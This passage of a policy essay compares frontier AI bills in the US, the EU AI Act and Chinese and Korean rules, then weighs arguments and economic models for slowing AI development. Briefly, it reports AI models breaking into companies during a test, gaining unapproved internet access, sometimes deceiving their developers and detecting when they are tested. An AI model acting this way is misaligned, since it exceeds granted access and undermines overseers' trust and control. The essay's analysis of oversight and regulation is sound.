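| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model |
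| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR comes closest to the way the FDA treats medicines. If the regulator had too few staff, the developer would have to wait. Under the other two bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, officials have to decide to stop a model, which favours the developer when the regulator is slow or the evidence is unclear. Another weakness of the revised FRONTIER Act is that, without federal standards, a developer and an official could easily disagree about what makes a model dangerous.

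Schiff's bill grew out of an idea he praised in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called for truly independent monitors inside AI companies and said only legislation could make every company accept them. His bill relies on private organisations for testing, so it would need the safeguards against lenient evaluators that Anthropic and ARI have suggested. SAFE AI avoids that problem by using government staff, but the government would have to compete with developers' salaries to hire them.

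Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only SAFE AI as requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. That requirement would cover research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It might not have prevented the break-in, because that happened during a test, but evaluators working inside the company might have noticed that models had gained unapproved internet access weeks earlier.

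The bill would also regulate development, not just release. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are a way to slow AI development, and a legislator could oppose them while supporting the bill's release tests. Other bills would ban or pause some AI development outright.

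Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If this had been law in 2026, the companies whose systems the models entered might have had a clearer way to seek compensation.

The press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the ordinary tests would begin in September 2028. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. But the regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and state laws would still apply in the meantime.

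Leaving state law alone is a large change from the summer, when the House draft and the Senate negotiators' text would both have overridden it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has set out six principles for a law that would address catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

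None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will have more power in the next Congress, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Maloy is only one vote, but her support for SAFE AI matters more because she is a Republican.

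### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is modelled on European product-safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Legislators set general requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. A product that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the requirements. Manufacturers assess most products themselves, but an outside body must assess riskier ones.

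The act applies this system to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. It then usually assesses its own compliance, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. AI built into an already regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing checks. The procedure for a recruitment program is therefore closer to American self-certification of cars than to European approval of cars.

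General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document how they built and tested a model, help the companies that build on it to understand its limits, and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", a threshold ten times lower than California's. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it. It must also:

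- evaluate the model, including with tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model from theft and intrusion

The developer can release the model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

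A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign agree to examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must normally give the Commission a report on a model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act, but must show in another way that it complies.

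The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late and companies complained that they could not comply without them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The dates for general-purpose models stayed the same. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

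### China and South Korea

China's rules come closer to requiring permission before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials examine the company's documents and may test the model before they accept the filing. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

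Under a technical standard published in 2024, the company compiles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. To pass the tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The standard limits both kinds of error, which few other AI rules do, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

But these tests are mainly for a different kind of danger. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of individual rights. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered internal tests like those that went wrong in 2026. Still, the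 rules show that a government can make hundreds of AI services undergo review before release, at least when it already supervises internet companies closely.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the models' lives, but it does not require them to get a licence before release.

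### What the public thinks of testing

Americans seem to support testing AI before release by large margins, although the results depend on what pollsters ask. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked people about a proposal to require AI programs that make decisions with a significant effect on people's lives to pass a government test before use. The test would check for bias, security weaknesses and breaches of regulations. After reading arguments for and against the proposal, 81% of respondents supported it, including large majorities of both parties.

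That question is about software for decisions such as hiring, so the answers do not show what people think about testing a general-purpose model for its ability to help with biological weapons. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked a broader question in spring 2025, offering a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Of about 3,100 adults, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% favoured independent experts, more than favoured the government or the companies themselves.

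Gallup's question at least mentions a drawback, but only in the abstract. People might answer differently if it described a particular loss, such as waiting another six months for a model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases. The question also combines safety rules with the pace of development, so the answers don't show who wants a slowdown and who would merely tolerate one. Hashim and colleagues mention a newer poll by their own publication, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

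## Why might slower AI development be better?

A developer could pass every safety test in the bills before Congress and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. People who want a slowdown think this pace is itself dangerous. They argue that safety research is behind, that laws and labour markets change slowly, that competition makes companies hurry, and that some possible mistakes are irreversible. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies joined him.

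### What the appeals asked for

People use "slowing down" to mean several things. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) used the term to include generally slower progress, a shift of money and researchers away from the most dangerous work, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong evidence that they are safe. Grace complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone had rarely even discussed slowing it down.

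Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if developers refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue, but no leading developer paused.

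In October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no time limit and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, but signatories describe it differently. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is quoted in the launch announcement, Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

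The announcement also reported a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone who wants regulation may still want to win a race.

### AI that helps to build AI

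In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concluded that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that it could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Its main reason is automated AI research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also published several measures of how much this helps and described their weaknesses.

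| What Anthropic measured | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Survey of 130 research staff | A typical estimate of 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI | Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower |
| Making the code that trains a small model run faster | About 52 times faster in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | Depends on how inefficient the original code was, and says little about real training runs |
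| Solving an open problem in safety research | AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Mythos Preview's choice beat the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic picked cases where the researcher had gone wrong; where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time |

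In the last test, the judge was another Claude model. *RSI Is the New AGI* says Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the report, along with a lot of sincere belief.

The figures are good evidence that AI does much of the routine work of AI research, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to work on. People still do the choosing and checking, which limits the overall speed. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only five times faster. Anthropic's staff, for example, already cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

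If AI learned to do the remaining 20%, that limit would disappear and progress would depend mainly on computing power. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more doubtful in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

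### Time for safety research

The oldest argument for slowing down goes like this:

1. Researchers do not yet know how to make the most capable models reliably safe, or how to show that they are.
2. At the present pace, developers will build much more dangerous models before researchers find out.
3. With more time, researchers could catch up.
4. Slower development would therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

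Plenty of evidence supports the first premise, including models that can tell when they are being tested. The second depends on forecasts. People disagree most about the third, partly because nobody knows how much time researchers need. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland was replying to an essay of 30 November in which Amodei argued for a slower pace but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and said he believed developers could build AI safely.

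The researcher Nora Belrose objected in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that safety research needs the newest models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Belrose argued, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, much of which proved irrelevant to later systems. A pause would leave them testing ideas on old models, and mistaken theories would go unchallenged.

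*We're not ready*, a 2023 post on pausing, argued that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of that time, and that it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce catastrophic risks. This argument is stronger now because the models of 2026 have broken into real companies and sometimes deceived their developers, so researchers no longer have to imagine the behaviour they want to prevent.

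Belrose's objection also applies much more to a pause than to a slower pace. If new models came out every year instead of every few months, researchers would still get them, and would have more time with each one. Apollo Research had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator with so little time would probably gain more from extra time with the current model than from seeing the next one sooner.

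Anthropic's experiment with safety research complicates the choice of when to slow down. If AI agents can do in days what takes people months, an extra year will yield more safety research once better agents exist. Grace mentions this as a reason to save a limited slowdown for later. But by then developers would have more dangerous models on their servers.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

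Chips would keep improving during a pause in training, and researchers would keep thinking of better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all these improvements at once. People call this unused potential an "overhang", and they fear it would produce a sudden leap in capability, leaving less time to notice and correct problems than steady progress would.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities after a one-year pause. Progress might resume at its old rate, leaving everything delayed by a year, or developers might catch up to where they would have been without the pause, eventually erasing the delay. AI Impacts expects something in between.

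The size of the leap depends on the length of the pause and on what continues during it. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. A six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 would then leave developers with about 15% more computing power for their money, and a three-year pause with 2.3 times as much. A reader commenting on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated a 64-fold increase over three years by assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. Neither estimate includes the extra chips that developers might buy and stockpile.

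In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same effect in several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record never quite returned to its old trend.

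The reasons Heninger suggests are that governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and students lose interest in a banned technology, and suppliers improve their products more slowly when a major customer stops buying. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* also argues that a pause would reduce research, investment and the number of people entering the field, so developers would face other shortages when it ended.

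These reasons are less convincing for a pause that covers only the largest training runs. Customers would still use existing models, so developers would still need chips. Methods would also improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow the discovery of better ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that even the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause, warns of very fast progress if an international agreement ends while a lot of computing power is unused.

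That paper also separates the danger of each step up in capability from the danger of having a model at a given level, which builds up for as long as the developer keeps it. It finds that a pause in which researchers learn nothing prolongs the time spent with the current model but, if computing power grows in the meantime, shortens the time spent at later, more dangerous levels.

Suppose the paused model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month and later models carry 1%. A six-month pause adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk, but if it shortens the time spent with the later models by two months, it also removes about 2 points. If the paused model carries a 1% monthly risk, the same pause adds about 6 points and removes only 2. With the paper's own numbers, a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the total risk if it starts after month 12.8.

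The result for early pauses assumes that a step in capability is no more dangerous when a developer takes it quickly. People who fear an overhang doubt this. They have less to fear from a slowdown that never stops progress completely, or from a pause that governments lift in stages, but Belrose expects governments to lift a pause abruptly or haphazardly.

### Time for everyone else

Another argument for slower development is that society needs time to adapt to AI, even if every model is obedient. Governments need time to write laws and hire inspectors, companies to repair their software, and workers to learn new jobs. When AI changes faster than they can respond, people suffer harm that slower change would have avoided.

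AI models could improve substantially during the 18-month delay before the SAFE AI Act's rules would apply. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, models would handle tasks about 23 times as long by the end of the delay. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be about six times as long.

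Defences have the same problem. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities. The slow part used to be finding vulnerabilities and is now repairing them.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". But they think how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capability. If they are right, many of AI's effects will arrive gradually even if the models improve quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. A hospital, for example, must test a system, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

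Kapoor and colleagues' work is a strong reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about criminals, who can use a new model without waiting for approval. Against such threats they propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected defence. They criticise people who concentrate on slowing capability, but are equally critical of protecting existing institutions for their own sake. For example, they would rather find out how to test drugs faster than leave slow trials as they are.

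Governments and companies might also waste the time they gained. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, called for new regulators, a system for tracking computing power, an auditing industry, liability rules and public money for safety research. Six months would not have been enough, since the SAFE AI Act allows 18 months to set up a single regulator.

Grace replies that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people would need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. This overstates the gain, because very few of those people work on AI safety. Grace argues more convincingly that public opinion and relations between governments can change in a year, as opinion about the pandemic did in February 2020.

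Scientists have also paused research before and used the time well. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which regulators later relaxed. They had a definite task, and the halt ended when they finished it. Anthropic wants any AI pause to specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. The 2025 statement gives conditions for ending its ban but doesn't name anyone to decide whether they have been met. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the policy analyst Dean Ball criticised the statement's lack of practical detail, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

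### Companies that would rather go slower

Every developer might prefer a slower pace and still hurry. The argument is:

1. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, investors and influence to its rivals.
2. All of them share the danger of going too fast, whoever causes the catastrophe.
3. Each developer therefore goes faster than it would if it could choose the pace for everyone.
4. A common slowdown would leave them all better off by their own standards.

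Grace uses a simple game to show how this can happen. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 units. The table gives one player's average result.

| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
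| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by doing whatever its rival does, so each will build if it expects the other to, even though both would rather have 0 than −6.

The numbers are invented, and they make a disaster no worse than losing to a rival. Suppose instead that a disaster is ten times as bad (−100) but only 10% likely. If the rival builds, you get −11 by building and −19 by holding back. If the rival does not, you get −2 by building and 0 by holding back. So the trap remains even when disaster is much less likely, at least if a second builder does not add to the risk. If the risk is low enough, though, each player does better by building whatever the other does, so they need an enforceable agreement to hold back.

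One objection is that a careful developer who slows down would only hand the lead to a careless one. Grace tested this in a more detailed model in which the rival ignores safety completely, an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work spreads to the rival. Under those assumptions, the careful developer should put everything into safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race, because its work will make the rival's AI safer. Other plausible assumptions give the opposite answer. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front.

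Sceptics can also question whether developers want to slow down. A common slowdown would spare the leading companies an expensive contest, and a promise to slow down if everyone else does commits them to nothing until everyone else agrees. Such promises are weak evidence of what the companies want. Companies could still be trapped in a race whatever their motives, and ending it would take either a law or an agreement that includes developers in China and lets each developer check that the others are complying.

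Commercial incentives also don't always determine whether a technology is developed. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy and the genetic modification of humans. Most countries have avoided human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement to do so. But holding back a technology can also do harm. Grace's list includes the FDA's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

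### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The case for caution is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people who lost control of a superintelligent AI might never regain it. A society that develops AI too slowly can usually speed up later, so it makes sense to risk being too slow when the alternative is risking a permanent mistake. The burden of proof in the 2025 statement is based on this reasoning.

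The case for slowing down is weakest where it assumes that people can always reverse a slowdown. During a delay, people also die whom better medicines might have saved. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now depends on an enormous flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". In that view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Belrose fears that a world authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny.

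Grace finds it hard to believe that a halt to AI research would last forever. Heninger's work gives some support to both sides, since temporary bans often outlast their deadlines but research on recombinant DNA did resume. The fear of an AI winter is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang, because a pause that drove away money and talent for decades would not end in a sudden leap. A critic can reasonably be unsure which would happen, but should not treat both as likely results of the same pause.

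The risk of permanent mistakes is a better reason to slow AI development at particular points than to slow all of it. A developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its servers, but may not be able to withdraw a model that has copied itself elsewhere or trained a successor that nobody understands. A pause would therefore have to come before either of these happens.

### Slowing some things and speeding up others

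A government could slow AI in general by limiting the growth of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated that slower growth in OpenAI's computing power could delay AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The estimate assumes that AI does not set off runaway progress by improving its own software. It also extends an older trend, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, so both dates may be too late. Such a limit is fairly simple to state, but it would hold back a model that designs medicines as much as one that designs weapons.

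The alternative is to slow the most dangerous capabilities and speed up the defences against them. The 2023 letter partly took this approach, since it applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and asked developers to make existing ones safer. Supporters of the 2025 statement want useful AI tools for health, energy and education, but not a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Governments could also pay for faster software repairs, or give defenders a new model months before everyone else. Both measures would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to stop training.

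It is difficult to develop one AI ability without also developing others. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit, and training a model to code better may also make it better at AI research. Belrose considers safety and capability research almost inseparable, because the methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful.

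Limits on automated AI research, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, look like the most promising kind of selective slowdown because they would also delay the other dangers. But the agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment were automating AI safety research, so a complete ban would have stopped them. An exemption for safety work would let them continue, but it would give developers a reason to describe as much of their research as possible as safety work.

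Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between the abilities to restrain AI, to make it safe, and to judge how dangerous it is. Slowing only the dangerous research depends heavily on the last of these. Officials who cannot tell which research is dangerous can still slow all AI research, but that also delays harmless work.

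## When do the gains from waiting exceed the costs?

A slowdown that holds back harmless work along with dangerous work is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to compare these harms. The models can show which beliefs about AI would justify a delay and how long it should last, but not how dangerous AI is.

### A worked example

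The simplest version, which is only an illustration, treats the launch of a very powerful AI system as a single decision. If people go ahead after t years, the chance of a catastrophe is p·e^(−kt), where p is the chance if they go ahead today and k is how fast safety work reduces it. A catastrophe causes a loss of V, and each year of delay costs c. The total expected loss is:

p·V·e^(−kt) + c·t

Waiting a little longer makes sense as long as it removes more expected loss than it adds. That stops being true at:

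t = ln(pkV/c)/k

If c is at least pkV, the delay costs more than it saves from the very first day, so there should be no delay.

Suppose p is 10% and k is 0.2, so the risk halves about every three and a half years. If V, the loss from a catastrophe, is set to 1 and each year of delay brings a loss of 0.005, the best delay is about seven years. By then the risk has fallen to 2.5%, and the total expected loss is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for going ahead at once. If each year of delay brings a loss of 0.02 instead, the best delay is zero.

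Setting V to 1 only fixes the unit, but people disagree about the other three numbers. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an existential disaster was 10% in a 2022 survey of AI experts. Some researchers consider disaster almost certain, and others dismiss it. Nobody has measured k, which depends on how well researchers use the time. The cost of delay depends on what AI would do for people and on which people count.

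Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. In this example, the best delay is zero if k is 0.05 or less, because waiting achieves so little. It peaks at a little over seven years when k is about 0.14, then falls to three years when k is 1, because researchers soon finish most of the work.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that nobody learns during the delay whether the system is dangerous and that the cost of waiting never changes. The published models relax these assumptions in different ways.

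### Waiting in order to learn

Delaying a technology can be useful even if the delay makes it no safer, because people may learn in the meantime whether it is safe. Suppose a technology has a nine in ten chance of being harmless and worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and a one in ten chance of doing 50 units of irreversible damage. Adopting it now is worth 4 units on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). Waiting a year to find out, and then adopting it only if it is harmless, is worth 8.1 units on average (0.9 × 9). If people could easily reverse the damage, they would have much less reason to wait.

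In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. They assume that society learns about the risks over time, and that a more productive technology also does more damage if it goes wrong, since a more capable AI system would do more harm if misused. In their online appendix, they calculate a damage threshold. Sectors that could do less damage than the threshold should adopt the technology, and the others should wait. The threshold rises as people become more confident that no disaster is coming.

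Acemoglu and Lensman found that the best path is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up over time. They also found that if the potential damage is large and grows with productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Rapid improvement raises the benefits, but it also increases the damage if people discover too late that the technology is dangerous.

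Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly, because they don't bear all the damage it causes. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A single rule for all sectors, such as a tax, would help but would generally not be enough, because AI could do more harm in some sectors than in others.

These results are about using a technology, so they support careful adoption in places like hospitals and courts more directly than they support slower training. Restricting adoption by sector would not have helped prevent the 2026 break-ins.

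Some dangers appear only when people use a technology, or use it on a large scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The company has more to gain or less to lose than the rest of society, and it may know things that the regulator does not.

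They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. If the company stays below the cap, it is holding back in case of bad news. Society is less keen to go ahead than the company is, so it benefits from that caution too. The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

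This is a formal argument for a speed limit instead of a pause of fixed length. But the proof covers only one company, with no rivals that might ignore the limit. The regulator must also calculate the limit from its own estimates of the benefits and dangers, which people disagree about.

### How much danger is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People can stop using AI whenever they like, after which they keep what they have gained and face no further risk.

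People should keep using the AI as long as the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life is less than the growth rate. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If the annual risk is 1%, the cost is 6% and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they value life more highly relative to extra consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start, so they should never begin.

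How soon they reach the stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich that person already is. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift it above. These are Jones's results for an annual risk of 1%:

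| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest possible welfare, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the economic literature. With that value, Jones's formula gives about eight years of AI use and an 8% risk of extinction. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to accept the risk.

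The ceiling matters much less if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away, and they don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make large risks of extinction acceptable, even to people who would refuse those risks for higher consumption alone.

Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he thinks either could be right. When γ is 1, the formula gives 40 years of AI at a 1% risk and none at 2%. It is therefore more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

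Waiting achieves nothing in this simple version, because the annual risk never falls. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024), which summarises and extends Jones's work, adds the possibility that safety improves during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the program that calculated the best pauses, and in the corrected results pausing was worthwhile in some cases. The correction suggests that such results are easy to get wrong, even when everyone agrees on the assumptions.

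### Could faster progress be safer?

Jones assumes that people are safe once they stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a different conclusion mainly because they don't make this assumption. If some dangerous technology already exists, stopping means living with its risk indefinitely, and even a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. Humanity can survive for long only by reaching a stage at which the annual risk falls towards zero, and faster progress would get it there sooner.

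The paper gives two reasons why the risk might fall. Some inventions, such as vaccines, protect people directly. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, because they already have plenty and more to lose. The risk would then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists think pollution follows the same pattern as a country grows richer. In one of the paper's simulations, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

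Whether speed helps depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose humanity has to take 20 steps in technology before it is safe, and consider the total risk at two different speeds:

| Source of the danger | One step a year | Two steps a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each year carries a 0.5% risk | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Each step carries a 0.5% risk | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Each step carries a 0.5% risk, or 1% if people hurry | 9.5% | 18% |

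Criminals' misuse of models already on the market fits the first row, because that danger lasts until better defences arrive. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system fits the second row, or the third if developers test less when they hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind of danger state risk and the second transition risk. They accept that faster progress can raise or lower transition risk, and that stopping completely is safest if all the risk is transition risk.

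Their most optimistic results also assume that all technologies speed up together and that governments spend the right amount on safety. If dangerous technology speeds up while defences develop at their old pace, acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could also prevent the safety spending meant to reduce the risk. Developers racing one another might have this problem.

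Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Progress can therefore also be too fast. Their work is a good reason not to freeze technology permanently, but it gives little reason not to slow frontier AI for a few years while medicine, computer security and safety research continue.

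### Superintelligence and people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped draw attention to AI as an extinction risk with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers the gains and costs of waiting from the point of view of people already alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will eventually die without some great advance in medicine, so he does not regard waiting as safe.

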